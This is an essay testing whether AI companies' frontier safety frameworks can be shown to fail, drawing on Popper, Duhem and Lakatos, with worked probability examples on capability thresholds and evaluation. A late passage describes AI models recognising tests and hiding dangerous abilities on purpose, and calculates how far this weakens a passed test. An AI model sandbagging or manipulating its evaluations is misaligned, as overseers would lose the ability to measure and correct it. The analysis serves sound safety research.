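# Are frontier AI safety frameworks written so they can never be shown to fail?

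## What safety frameworks promise, and three ways one could fail

A safety framework is a policy in which an AI company sets out how it will identify and limit severe risks from its most capable models. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers harms on the scale of thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) covers existential threats and the destabilization of global systems. Lesser harms fall under other company rules, such as usage policies. The companies write the frameworks, run most of the tests and judge the results themselves, and critics doubt that such a framework could ever be shown to fail. Whether the critics are right depends on what the companies promise, which includes several different things.

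### The working parts

OpenAI's framework is a convenient one to take apart, since nearly every step in it has a name and an owner.

A safety framework starts with threat models, which describe how an AI model could lead to severe harm. In one OpenAI threat model, a person with only basic technical training uses an AI model to create a known biological weapon. OpenAI tracks a danger closely only if the path to harm is plausible, the company can measure the relevant ability, and the harm is severe, was not possible with the tools of about 2021, and is either immediate or impossible to remedy. Three areas currently qualify: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI self-improvement, meaning models that speed up AI research.

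The threat model is used to set a capability threshold, a described level of dangerous ability that should trigger stronger safeguards. OpenAI sets two thresholds in each area, High and Critical. In biology, a model reaches High when it gives a novice "meaningful" help in creating a known threat. It reaches Critical when an expert could use it to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or when the model, connected to laboratory equipment, could carry out the whole process without human involvement.

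Evaluations then measure how close a model is to a capability threshold. OpenAI first runs automated tests, with scores set in advance that indicate a model may have crossed it, and follows up where needed with slower work such as laboratory studies and attempts by experts to draw out the dangerous ability. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) adds "alert thresholds" that should trigger before a model reaches the critical level, early enough for the company to prepare. OpenAI treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on a model's abilities, because users may later find ways to get more out of the same model.

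Someone therefore has to decide whether a model has reached a threshold, and that formal decision is called the determination. At OpenAI, a panel of company leaders called the Safety Advisory Group reads the results and applies "holistic judgment" to all the evidence. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate.

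If a model has crossed a threshold, its developer must have safeguards in place. Some protect against malicious users (trained refusals, monitoring, vetting of customers), some against harm the model might cause on its own, and some against theft of the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. OpenAI judges its safeguards as a whole by whether they will "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. Wording like this, which sets how good safeguards must be, is a framework's sufficiency standard.

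The last step is the decision to train or release. The Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, OpenAI's leadership decides, and a board committee provides oversight. At the High level, OpenAI requires sufficient safeguards before release. At the Critical level, it also requires them before further development.

In short, OpenAI promises that if a model can give a novice meaningful help in making a known biological weapon, the company will not release it until safeguards sufficiently minimize the risk. The promise combines a condition about what the model can do with a commitment about what the company will do, and evidence about one may not bear on the other.

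Anthropic has partly moved away from this form. It still lists capability thresholds, but next to each one it now puts its own plans and, in a separate column, recommendations for the whole industry that it says it cannot commit to alone. It relies more on the Risk Report, a public assessment of overall risk that it must publish every three to six months. Anthropic has to explain in the report whether, and why, it believes the benefits of its models justify their risks.

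### From the first policies to the current ones

The idea came in 2023 from METR, a research organization that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. Anthropic published the first policy on 19 September that year. OpenAI (2025) dates its first version to December 2023 and describes it as "a living document". Google DeepMind lists its version 1.0 under 17 May 2024. That same month, at an AI summit in Seoul, sixteen companies committed to publishing such policies, and four more have joined since.

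METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve frameworks published by December 2025, from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. METR found capability thresholds in nine of them and conditions for halting development in eight. All twelve provide for their own revision.

California's Senate Bill 53 now requires large developers to write, publish and comply with a framework, and signatories to the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI are expected to define measurable tiers of risk. OpenAI addresses both in a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it designates as its framework under the California law. It also maintains the *Preparedness Framework*, which it calls the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

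On 8 April, Meta announced in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) that it had reworked its original Frontier AI Framework and renamed it the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, which covers chemical and biological weapons, cybersecurity and loss of control. The position at five leading developers in December 2026, including this change, is as follows.

| Company | Framework | Current version |
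|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy | 3.4, effective 8 July 2026 |
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework | 2, dated 15 April 2025; rewrite announced |
| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework | 3.1, published 17 April 2026 |
| Meta | Advanced AI Scaling Framework | 2 |
| xAI | Risk Management Framework | on METR's list of December 2025 |

OpenAI's entry may become outdated, because the company said on 18 August that it was rewriting the document (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still applied the existing thresholds to Astra, the company's newest model. OpenAI does not appear to have published a replacement since.

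### The charge

Critics object to the frameworks' wording and to the fact that the company that writes it also interprets it, and their case does not require bad faith. "Meaningful" help to a novice has no number attached, so two honest people can read the same test results and disagree about whether a model has crossed the line. They can also disagree about whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" a risk, and the company settles both questions. OpenAI's framework also has a competitor clause, a provision that lets a company's duties depend on what its rivals do. Under it, OpenAI may lower its requirements if another developer releases a comparably dangerous system without comparable protection. OpenAI must meet conditions first, including a public acknowledgment, but the revision that contained the clause still split safety experts, according to Fortune (2025). A company can also rewrite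 its framework if it finds the text awkward.

Each of these features has an ordinary justification, but critics object to the combination. Suppose a released model helps someone carry out a serious attack. The company can reply that the model was below the threshold on the evidence available at the time, that the safeguards were sufficient and the attacker exceptional, that a rival's model would have served just as well, or that a new version of the framework has already dealt with the problem. If some such reply is always available, a company's statement that it followed its framework gives the public almost no information about whether its models are safe. Philosophers of science, especially Karl Popper and Imre Lakatos, studied the same pattern in theories that survive every test.

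Critics who have reviewed particular frameworks tend to be more measured. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post on the newsletter AI Lab Watch, rated the 2025 version clearly better than the previous one. But it said the sections on safeguards give no level of assurance, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment". *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review on the newsletter Frontier Risk, also found an overall improvement but objected to a reliance on "internal judgment with limited external accountability". Both posts object that the frameworks rule out too little. Neither provides enough support for the stronger claim that they rule out nothing at all.

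The companies concede a fair amount of this looseness. Anthropic writes that it cannot yet specify in much detail which evaluations will decide whether a model has passed a threshold, and that developers may differ greatly on what makes a good risk assessment. Google DeepMind expects "some level of subjective analysis" in its assessments. People still dispute how much of the looseness the state of the science requires, and whether the frameworks contain anything firm enough to fail once it is allowed for.

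### Breach, false finding and policy failure

"Fail" can mean three things here, and arguments about frameworks often slide from one to another.

A *breach* occurs when a company does not do what its framework said it would do. If Anthropic went a year without a Risk Report, that would be a breach, and anyone could confirm it by checking the dates. The charge that no event could count as a failure is therefore false if taken literally. The more serious version of the charge concerns the clauses that matter most for safety, which seldom set a date.

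A *false finding* occurs when the company follows its procedure, and so breaks no promise, but reaches a wrong conclusion about a model or a safeguard. For example, the testers might do everything the framework requires and the panel might determine that the model is below the High threshold, only for an outside group to show six months later that it had been above the threshold all along.

A *policy failure* occurs when the company follows the framework and serious harm, or a serious risk of it, still arises. A false finding can cause this, but so can a gap in the framework. In 2025, for example, OpenAI moved persuasion out of its framework to handle it under other policies. If a model turned out to be capable of manipulating people on a disastrous scale, there might be no breach and no false finding, since the framework no longer requires a finding on persuasion. The company may also have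 seen the risk, judged that the benefits outweighed it, and gone ahead as its policy allows.

A clause can be able to fail in one way but not in another. Under its framework, Google DeepMind will deem a model's risk acceptable for further development and deployment if its assessment indicates that the model has reached none of the capability levels. Releasing a new frontier model to the public with no assessment would be a breach, because the framework requires one before a new model's first external deployment (with an exception for low-risk cases such as a small group of trusted testers). But if the company ran the assessment and it missed a real ability to help with weapons, the company would still keep its promise by deeming the risk acceptable, because the clause depends on what the assessment indicates, whatever the model can actually do. No later discovery about the model, nor even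 an actual attack, could show that the company had broken the clause.

The company does, however, give the reason that a model below the levels should not have the abilities needed to contribute substantially to a severe outcome. Outsiders could refute this claim by demonstrating that the model has those abilities. So although a false finding would not break the promise in this bullet point, it could undermine the factual claim made alongside it.

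Most of the frameworks mix promises with factual claims. The test of a promise is what the company did, and the test of a factual claim is evidence about models and safeguards. For instance, OpenAI stated in April 2025 that it had no model with Critical capabilities, which was either true or false at the time, regardless of any promise. Some statements are neither promises nor factual claims. Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap, a published plan for improving its protections, sets public goals that the company says are "not hard commitments". Anthropic has undertaken to report a missed goal, but missing one would not be a breach. Roughly once a year, Anthropic also commissions an outside review of whether it kept its main procedural commitments. The review doesn't cover outcomes, so it could catch a breach, but a policy failure would be outside its scope.

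A framework's promises and claims rest on the assumption that a company which follows it will keep the risk low. The public presumably cares most about this assumption, but it is the hardest part to test, because catastrophes would be rare even under a poor framework. Suppose, for illustration, that a good framework leaves a 0.1 percent chance of catastrophe each year and a useless one leaves 2 percent. The probability of ten years without a catastrophe would then be about 99 percent under the good framework and about 82 percent under the useless one, so a quiet decade would favor the good one by a ratio of only 1.2 to 1. A catastrophe within the decade would favor the useless one by roughly 18 to 1, but that strong evidence would come only after the harm the framework was meant to prevent. Until then, anyone testing the assumption has to look at smaller events, such as an attack that nearly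 worked or a model that did something its evaluations had ruled out.

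## How a claim is shielded from refutation: Popper, Albert and Lakatos

An attack that nearly worked counts against a safety framework only if someone can say which part it counts against. Scientific theories have long raised the same difficulty, because when an experiment goes wrong, their defenders can nearly always blame something other than the theory, and sometimes they are right. Philosophers of science have tried to work out which of these defenses are legitimate. Much, but not all, of what they found applies to company policies.

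### What a claim rules out

Karl Popper, an Austrian-born philosopher, set out the logic of refutation in *Falsifiability* (1934), a chapter of *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*. He uses "basic statement" to mean a statement that describes a single occurrence at a particular place and time. A theory is falsifiable, or refutable, if it divides all conceivable basic statements into those it contradicts, called its potential falsifiers, and those it permits, with at least one statement in each group. For example, a report of a white raven at any particular place would contradict "All ravens are black". "There is a white raven somewhere" has no potential falsifiers, because however many black ravens people report, the white one could be somewhere else.

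On Popper's account, to assert a theory is only to assert that its potential falsifiers are false. The more a theory rules out, the more content it has. "It will rain tomorrow or it won't" is certain to be true but useless as a forecast, because it permits every kind of weather.

If a theory implies one result and we observe another, the theory is false. Successful predictions don't prove a theory true, because false theories can also make correct predictions.

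The same asymmetry applies to testing AI models. "No method will get this model to give a novice meaningful help with a known biological weapon" has the form of the claim about black ravens, so one demonstration would refute it. "Some method will" has the form of the claim about the white raven. Testers can prove it by finding such a method but cannot refute it by failing to find one. So a determination that a model is below a capability threshold looks like the kind of claim Popper wanted, provided the threshold is clear enough for people to agree on what would count as a demonstration.

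Popper thought that refuting a theory required a reproducible effect, or at least something other people could check, rather than a single odd report. His example was a report of a family of white ravens at the New York zoo. Anyone could go and look, and if the birds had died, there would be witnesses and documents to examine.

### Where to put the blame

The French physicist Pierre Duhem argued in 1906 that physicists never test a hypothesis on its own. They derive a prediction from the hypothesis together with assumptions about their instruments, the starting conditions and the absence of disturbances. If the prediction fails, they can deduce that the hypothesis or at least one of the assumptions is false, but not which.

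*Criticism and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes* (Lakatos, 1968) describes a case in which scientists blamed the wrong assumption for a conflict between theory and measurement. The English chemist William Prout proposed in 1815 that the atomic weights of all pure elements are whole numbers, taking hydrogen as the unit. Chlorine's measured weight was 35.5, and in 1860 the chemist Jean Stas concluded that Prout's idea had no foundation. But the measurement contradicted Prout only if the chlorine was a single pure element. Chemists assumed it was because they had put it through every purifying procedure they knew. Chlorine is actually a mixture of two kinds of atom, with weights close to 35 and 37, that behave almost identically in chemical reactions. Ernest Rutherford's school worked out after 1910 that elements could be mixed in this way.

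A safety framework is also a bundle of assumptions, so a failure doesn't by itself show which one was wrong. Suppose a released model helps with an attack that its evaluations had seemed to rule out. The company may have drawn the threshold in the wrong place or run weak tests. The panel may have misread good tests, or engineers may have installed a weaker safeguard than the one the panel reviewed. Duhem's problem gives the company an honest reason to look for the faulty part, and it may be right to blame one test and keep the rest of its framework. But a less honest company can always use the same reasoning to excuse a failure.

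### Popper's four stratagems

Popper considered the excuses when arguing with the conventionalists, who held that the laws of nature are definitions people have chosen. Hans Cornelius, a philosopher in this tradition, treated the melting point of lead as part of what "lead" means. A metal that resembled lead in every other way but melted at a different temperature would not be lead, so no sample could refute the law. A sufficiency standard would work the same way if "sufficient safeguards" came to mean whatever safeguards the company's panel had approved.

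Popper listed four "conventionalist stratagems" for rescuing a theory and proposed a rule against each. The table's last column adds an invented counterpart for a safety framework.

| Stratagem | Popper's rule | Invented counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Add a hypothesis that explains the failure away | Accept it only if it makes the theory more testable | "The attacker was exceptionally skilled" |
| Change a definition | Examine the result as a new theory, and never change usage silently | "Meaningful" help comes to require more help than it used to |
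| Doubt the experimenter | Accept a repeatable experiment or answer it with another | The company dismisses an outside team's result without rerunning the test |
| Doubt the theorist's ability | Disregard derivations that someone may find in the future | "Better analysis will show that the model was safe" |

The rule about added hypotheses matters most. A hypothesis added to save a theory should make the theory rule out more than it did before, which gives it a new way to be proved wrong. "The attacker was exceptionally skilled" could meet this standard if the company also said that people below a stated level of skill would fail with the same model, and let someone test this. Without that prediction, the remark adds nothing that can be checked.

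Popper allowed some harmless exceptions, such as dismissing a measurement as an error when no one can repeat it. A company can likewise blame one strange test result on a faulty setup. But if it gives the same explanation every time, it is in effect making a general claim about its test equipment, which others can ask it to support.

Critics can easily mistake a testable rescue of a theory for an untestable one. Popper's example of a bad rescue was the hypothesis of George FitzGerald and Hendrik Lorentz that bodies contract as they move through the ether, the medium supposed to carry light. They introduced it to reconcile the ether theory with an experiment by Albert Michelson and Edward Morley, and Popper wrote that it had no falsifiable consequences. The philosopher Adolf Grünbaum pointed out in 1959 that it did. According to Lakatos (1978), in *The methodology of scientific research programmes*,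 experimenters had tested FitzGerald's version and quickly refuted it. Before accusing a company of an ad hoc change, a critic should therefore check whether the new wording can be tested.

An imaginary conventionalist in Popper's chapter objects that if people can rescue any theory, then no theory is really falsifiable. Popper calls such objections "incontestable". He accepts that the logical form of a system of statements does not show whether it is refutable, because that depends on the methods people apply to it. Scientists therefore have to decide not to use stratagems that rescue a theory from refutation.

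If he is right, we cannot tell from a safety framework's text alone whether it is refutable. A company could write a precise threshold and reinterpret it after every bad result, or write a vague one and then announce, before testing a model, exactly which results it would count as a crossing. The wording still matters a good deal, because a company can easily reinterpret vague wording without anyone being sure that it has.

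### Immunization

Popper later called this "immunization", a term he took from Hans Albert, a German philosopher who extended Popper's approach to ethics, theology and politics. Ondráček (2021) quotes Popper as writing that every theory can be "immunized" against criticism and that "we must exclude at least some immunizations". The phrase "at least some" leaves room for legitimate rescues.

In *Immunizing Strategies and Epistemic Defense Mechanisms*, Boudry and Braeckman (2011) distinguish two ways a belief system can become invulnerable. An immunizing strategy is an argument that defenders bring in from outside to protect the system. An epistemic defense mechanism has the same effect but is built into the system. For example, a theory about a perfect cover-up itself implies that investigators will find no evidence of one.

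For safety frameworks, this difference affects where critics need to look. A clause that let a company weigh all the evidence "holistically", without requiring it to accept any result, would be a defense mechanism, and a careful reader could find it on the day of publication. If the company said after an incident that the attacker was exceptional, and offered nothing to check, that would be an immunizing strategy. Critics who read only the frameworks will miss it because it isn't in the text. Looking only at incidents has a different risk, since critics may then mistake an escape built into the framework for an improvised one.

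Boudry and Braeckman also describe people who switch between a strong and a weak version of the same theory. The philosopher Nicholas Shackel named this after the motte and bailey, a medieval castle whose defenders lived on pleasant open land and retreated to a tower when attacked. A company would be doing this if it told customers that its framework keeps its models safe and then, after an incident, said it had only promised to follow a procedure. Critics can switch in the other direction, by treating every harmful event as a broken promise.

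### When a rescue is progress

Popper's rules, taken strictly, require scientists to reject a theory at the first reproducible conflict with observation. The philosopher Imre Lakatos objected that hardly any theory would survive this. When Newton published his theory of gravitation, it did not properly explain the moon's motion, but physicists rightly kept it.

Lakatos judged research programs, which are long series of related theories. Each program has a hard core of claims that its supporters decide in advance not to give up. They may change the assumptions in the protective belt around it when a prediction fails. In the Newtonian program, the core was the three laws of motion and the law of gravitation. The belt included assumptions about how many planets there are and how telescopes work.

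Lakatos illustrated this with an invented story. A planet strays slightly from the path that Newton's laws predict. A Newtonian astronomer keeps the laws and proposes that an unknown small planet is pulling the first one off course. The astronomer calculates where the small planet must be and asks for a telescope large enough to see it. When the telescope shows nothing, the astronomer suggests that a cloud of cosmic dust is hiding the small planet and sends up a satellite to find the cloud. When the satellite finds nothing, the astronomer questions the theory behind the satellite's instruments.

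The astronomer never considers giving up Newton's laws, but Lakatos still regarded this as good science, as long as some of the guesses are eventually confirmed. Each guess that saved the laws gave other astronomers a place to look and a prediction of what they should find there. An astronomer who had just said "something must be disturbing it" would have protected the laws equally well but given other astronomers nothing specific to look for.

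Lakatos turned this into a definition. It applies to a series of theories in which scientists make each new version to deal with some conflict with the evidence. The series is theoretically progressive if each version predicts some new fact that the previous one gave no reason to expect, and empirically progressive if some of these predictions also come true. A series is progressive if it is both, and degenerating otherwise. Lakatos's favorite example of degeneration was Marxism. It made bold early predictions, including that the first socialist revolution would come in the most industrially developed society, and its supporters explained each failure after the fact.

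He also distinguished three faults that can make a rescue ad hoc:

- It adds no new content.
- It adds content, but nobody has confirmed any of it.
- It adds content that someone has confirmed, but it is a patch with no connection to the program's general plan.

Companies can revise a framework in all three ways. A company might only soften the wording. It might add a commitment that it never carries out, or a sound rule against the last incident without considering what could go wrong next.

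Lakatos illustrated the stratagem of changing definitions in *Proofs and Refutations*, a classroom dialogue about a theorem in geometry. For an ordinary solid with flat faces, the number of corners minus the number of edges plus the number of faces is 2. A cube, for example, has 8 corners, 12 edges and 6 faces, and 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. One student then produces a cube with a smaller cubical hole sealed inside it, which has 16 corners, 24 edges and 12 faces, giving 4. Another student defends the theorem by calling this object a monster, not a true polyhedron, and redefining "polyhedron" to exclude it. More counterexamples arrive and the definition changes again. Lakatos called this "monster-barring". Each new definition saves the theorem, but the student can never say beforehand what the next one will exclude.

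Monster-barring is tempting wherever a rule depends on a category. After a serious incident, a company might say that the harm was not of the "severe" kind its framework covers. That could be true, since frameworks leave lesser harms to other policies. To find out, one can check whether the company drew the boundary in the same place before the incident.

### How long to wait

New research programs often look bad at first, and Lakatos thought that scientists should protect them for a while from established rivals. The kinetic theory, which explains heat as the motion of particles, seemed to lag behind a competing theory for decades. It overtook its rival in 1905, when physicists used it to explain the jittery movement of tiny grains in water. If physicists had insisted on quick results, they would have abandoned the theory before then.

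The philosopher Paul Feyerabend gave another reason for patience in *Criticism and the Growth of Knowledge* (1970). Scientists test a theory with the help of other sciences, which may be less developed than the theory. Copernicus's astronomy needed a good account of how people see through telescopes, and nobody had one. A new theory can therefore fail its tests because the sciences behind the tests are out of date.

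AI companies can make a similar plea, since the methods for measuring dangerous abilities are not much older than the frameworks themselves.

But Feyerabend also saw the weakness in Lakatos's position. A series of theories that looks degenerating today may recover tomorrow, so the standard has no practical force without a time limit. Feyerabend called it a "verbal ornament" in that case. Yet any limit will seem arbitrary, for the same reason that Popper's quick rejections did: "if you are permitted to wait, why not wait a little longer?"

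Lakatos replied that he was judging programs and had never meant to tell scientists when to leave them. In his view, a scientist may rationally stay with a degenerating program as long as they do not "deny its poor public record". He thought journals should normally reject the resulting papers, and foundations should refuse to fund the work.

Lakatos's answer is reasonable for physics, where a stubborn theorist mostly wastes his or her own time. It is less reassuring for AI companies. If a company keeps releasing models under a framework that is doing badly, other people bear much of the risk, and the company doesn't need a journal's approval to continue. Lakatos's answer also depends on a public record, and much of the record of a safety framework is inside the company.

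It is easier to set a deadline for a policy than for a theory. Nobody in 1815 could have said how many years Prout's idea would need, but a company can put a date in its framework, as Anthropic does for its Risk Reports. It could also set a date for replacing a vague standard with a measurable one, and so choose its own answer to Feyerabend's question of how long to wait.

### From theories to promises

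Popper's logic applies directly only to the factual claims in a safety framework, because a company can break a promise, but no observation can show the promise to be false.

Three of Popper's ideas still apply to promises. One is content, meaning how much a statement rules out. "We will not release the model before an outside laboratory has tested it" rules out a particular action, while "We will take appropriate care" rules out very little, at least if the company decides what is appropriate.

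Another requirement, which Popper states in a passage that Lakatos quotes, is that "criteria of refutation have to be laid down beforehand". Scientists need this rule because they are fond of their theories and can reinterpret the criteria after seeing the results. A company that interprets its own threshold just before a valuable product launch has a stronger motive to do this than most scientists.

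The ad hoc test checks whether a revised theory predicts something new. One can also adapt it to frameworks by comparing what the old and new versions rule out, to see whether the new one adds anything that people can check. If the new version only removes commitments, the company has retreated. This doesn't show that the retreat was wrong, because the company may have had a good reason, such as dropping a duty that turned out to be pointless.

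Other parts of the analogy fail. High content is a merit in a theory that has survived its tests, but a framework can rule out a lot and be refutable throughout yet still be bad. For example, a company's promise never to release a model on a Tuesday would be highly refutable but would not make anyone safer.

Popper counted a theory as refuted only if the effect contradicting it was reproducible, but a single missed report is already a breach of a safety framework, and nobody should wait for a second catastrophe to confirm the first. Lakatos held that scientists have not falsified a theory until they have a better one. A company that has broken a commitment cannot defend itself by saying that nobody else has written a better framework. That defense has some force against a charge that the policy failed, because the same harm might have happened under any framework that people know how to write.

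The most important difference is that people may rightly alter a promise when circumstances change or when keeping it would do harm. In private life, the person who received the promise can usually release the one who made it. A company that publishes a framework has made its promise to the public, so there is no obvious person to ask, and in practice the company releases itself.

It therefore matters when a company changes a safeguard requirement. If the change comes before the requirement applies to any of its models, the company is changing its future obligations, and people can debate the merits. If the company makes the same change after releasing a model that fell short of the old requirement, that release is still a breach. In both cases, it is useful to follow Popper's rule about definitions, which is to treat the amended text as a new one and examine it again from the beginning.

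### What silence is worth

Most of the time no one reports that a framework has failed. This is reassuring only to the extent that people would be likely to notice a failure.

Suppose a company applies its framework to a new model in 1,000 cases, and something goes seriously wrong in 300 of them. The starting chance of failure is then 0.3, a number chosen for illustration. If 90 percent of failures come to light and there are no false alarms, 270 failures are reported and 30 stay hidden. Nobody reports a failure in those 30 cases or in the 700 sound ones, so the chance that a case with no reported failure hides one is 30 in 730, or about 0.04.

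If only 10 percent of failures would show, 270 stay hidden among 970 quiet cases, and the chance is about 0.28. Silence has moved the estimate from 0.30 to 0.28, which is hardly worth mentioning. Writing *d* for the share of failures that would show, the general formula is:

chance of failure, given silence = 0.3 × (1 − *d*) / (0.3 × (1 − *d*) + 0.7)

The value of *d* can easily be low. For a failure to show, it usually has to leave a trace, someone willing to report it has to see the trace, and that person has to be free to speak. If the chances of these are 80, 50 and 50 percent, each assuming the previous step has happened, *d* is only 20 percent. Silence then lowers the chance of failure from 0.30 to about 0.26.

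The value of *d* also depends on the kind of failure. If a company doesn't publish a public report by its due date, outsiders will notice almost at once. A false finding may stay hidden as long as outsiders lack the access to repeat the tests. People would almost certainly notice a catastrophe, but they could easily miss a serious risk of one that happened to cause no harm.

Some reports of failure are false alarms, and a low *d* makes these a larger share of all reports. Suppose critics wrongly report a failure in 5 percent of the sound cases, which is 35 of the 700. When 90 percent of real failures show, there are 270 true reports and 35 false ones, so a report is right about 89 percent of the time. When 10 percent show, there are 30 true reports and 35 false ones, so a report is more likely wrong than right. If the public can't easily see what happens inside a company, it has reason to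 doubt both the company's reassurances and the accusations against it.

The philosopher of statistics Deborah Mayo has a related idea, the severe test, under which a good result supports a claim only if the test would very probably have given a worse result had the claim been false. A quiet year is a fairly severe test of "nothing went wrong" if 90 percent of failures would show, but hardly a test at all if 10 percent would. Mayo objects to assigning starting probabilities to hypotheses, and avoiding them is an advantage here because nobody knows the true value of the 0.3. People can disagree about that number and still agree that a company which raises *d* has made its good record stronger evidence.

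### Four questions for every clause

These ideas give four questions to ask about any clause in a safety framework.

1. *What does it rule out?* There should be some action by the company, or some fact about a model, that would conflict with the clause. It should be possible to describe it before it happens.
2. *Who decides?* If the company alone judges whether the conflict has occurred, the clause may come to mean whatever the company concludes.
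3. *Could an outsider tell?* This is the question about *d*. A clause can rule out a great deal and still be of little use as evidence if nobody outside the company would ever learn that it had failed.
4. *Does a change add anything checkable?* When the company revises or reinterprets the clause, the new version should give people something to check that the old one did not, or the company should admit that it has retreated and explain why.

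## Thresholds: can anyone tell when one has been crossed?

Capability thresholds are written in ordinary English. Anthropic sets its lower threshold for chemical and biological weapons at AI systems that can "significantly help" people with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, to make and use weapons that could cause a catastrophe. OpenAI's High threshold for the same danger is "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices, where "counterfactual" means compared with what they could do without the model. Before either threshold can trigger anything, someone has to turn its wording into tests, run them and decide what the results mean.

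### From a phrase to a decision

Suppose a company gives a harmless laboratory task to 200 novices and lets half of them use its model. Of the 100 without the model, 20 succeed, compared with 32 of the 100 who have it. One reader could call the help significant because successes rose by 60 percent, and another could point out that about two thirds of the people with the model still failed, without either making a mistake. If making a weapon took five such tasks in a row, and success at one did not affect the chance of success at the next, a novice's chance of finishing all five would rise from about 1 in 3,000 to about 1 in 300, which is a tenfold increase but still a small chance.

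The two readers may also disagree about what to compare the new model with. If the comparison group can use last year's models, each release will seem to add little, even if ten releases together add a great deal. OpenAI avoids this by comparing its models with the tools of 2021. Anthropic suggests a similar fixed baseline for its higher weapons threshold, a world with only the best AI models of 2023, but gives none for its lower threshold.

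Google DeepMind defines its critical capability levels by their consequences. In the September 2025 version of its framework, a model reaches the level for weapons of mass destruction if it helps people with low to medium resources enough to cause additional expected harm on a severe scale. Anyone applying this definition literally would have to estimate how many people would attempt an attack, which no test of the model can measure.

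Since nobody can run the real experiment, companies use proxies. A model reaches Anthropic's higher weapons threshold, which concerns novel weapons, if a well-funded team could use the model in place of one of perhaps only hundreds of world-leading specialists. To test this in Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic had participants work with the model on two scenarios, one about bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and one about rare-earth elements. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the results from the system card, the report a company publishes about a new model.

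In the two scenarios, 13 of 16 and 14 of 16 participants reported that they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without it would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for the earlier Claude Opus 5.5. But no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic found "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment" in the model's work. A reader could conclude that the model was starting to replace experts if their knowledge of the literature is what makes them scarce, but that it was nowhere near doing so if the reason is their judgment.

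Anthropic decided that the model had not crossed the threshold. Mowshowitz, a blogger who has reviewed many system cards, agreed, but asked what higher number would have counted as crossing it. He considers such decisions "a function of vibes", although most turn out well. Popper would have asked the same question, since it concerns criteria that the company could have written down before the test.

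The lack of a figure matters most when models improve in small steps. Anthropic judged that another model, Claude Opus 5, had not crossed its automated-research threshold, partly because the model's research abilities were comparable to those of Claude Mythos 5. Each such comparison may be sound, but after a long series of slight improvements, the latest model could be far more capable than the first. Mowshowitz doubts that Anthropic's method in biology would detect the decisive step in advance.

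Independent researchers cannot easily repeat the work either. MCNAIR, a group that reviewed Anthropic's assessment of the previous model, Mythos 5.1, against the novel-weapons threshold, noted that the assessment depended on labor-intensive evaluations. Automated tests are cheap to rerun, but a trial with expert participants takes time, money, and access to a version of the model without its usual restrictions.

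Indicative scores set in advance, like OpenAI's, help somewhat. But a high score only gives the company a reason to look more closely, and the company may then find reasons to discount it. Anthropic describes a similar case in the system card for Mythos 5.1. On a test of running influence campaigns, a version of the model not trained to refuse harmful requests scored in the range that Anthropic associates with a higher threshold for harmful manipulation. Anthropic classified the result as inconclusive because the test seemed to have become too easy to distinguish between strong models and the targets were simulated people.

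Both objections are reasonable, but Anthropic knew before the test that the targets were simulated, and it would presumably have taken a low score as some reassurance. Under Popper's rule, anyone who doubts an experiment should respond with another experiment, which here would mean a harder test with human targets.

### What a passed test is worth

A low score offers limited reassurance because it is only a lower bound on what a model can do. Users may have years with a model that testers had for a few weeks, and they can connect it to new tools or run many copies of it together.

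Tests also become too easy. In June, METR (2026) ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model solved some that no public model had solved in METR's earlier evaluations. METR could not use these tasks to put an upper bound on the model's abilities, and wrote that it would have to develop harder ones. It still thought that Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, but it based this view partly on the trend across earlier models and on information from Anthropic.

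By August, Anthropic had the same difficulty with its own tests. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) quotes the company as writing that its most concrete evaluations "no longer capture increases in models' capabilities". Anthropic was therefore less confident than before in its assessment of Model 2, which it uses only internally. When a test stops distinguishing between models, a company has to rely more on staff surveys, trends and expert opinion, which are harder for outsiders to check than a score.

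A model may also recognize a test and underperform on purpose. Anthropic warns in its policy that AI systems may increasingly be able to "detect and manipulate testing". Its August *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that models may notice evaluations more often than the company believes.

Passing a test can be much weaker evidence of safety if models can recognize the test and hide what they can do. Suppose testers think there is a 20 percent chance that a model has a dangerous ability, and their test detects the ability in 90 percent of the models that have it. If the model passes, the chance falls to about 2 percent. Now suppose half of the models that the test would have caught recognize it and hide the ability. The test then catches only 45 percent of dangerous models, and the chance after a pass is about 12 percent. The testers would see the same score in both cases and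 might not know which case they were in.

### Anthropic's automated-research threshold

The threshold at which AI takes over AI research has had the most eventful history. Anthropic chose to measure AI research before other sciences because current models are probably good at it and the company can assess it more easily. It also fears that faster AI research could bring on the other dangers very quickly. Under version 3.4 of its policy, which took effect on 8 July 2026, Anthropic will consider the threshold met if it determines that either of two conditions holds.

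Anthropic's *replacement* condition is that its models could fully substitute for all of its research scientists and research engineers at competitive cost, defined as within a factor of 5. Google DeepMind's September 2025 version required a model to automate the work of any Google team focused on improving AI for about what the team costs. A model that could replace everyone at four times the cost would meet Anthropic's condition but probably not Google DeepMind's.

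A model could transform research without meeting the replacement condition. If AI did 99 percent of the work and people were still needed for the rest, the company would not have replaced its staff. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) criticized an earlier Anthropic argument for missing the possibility that AI could substantially accelerate research before fully automating it.

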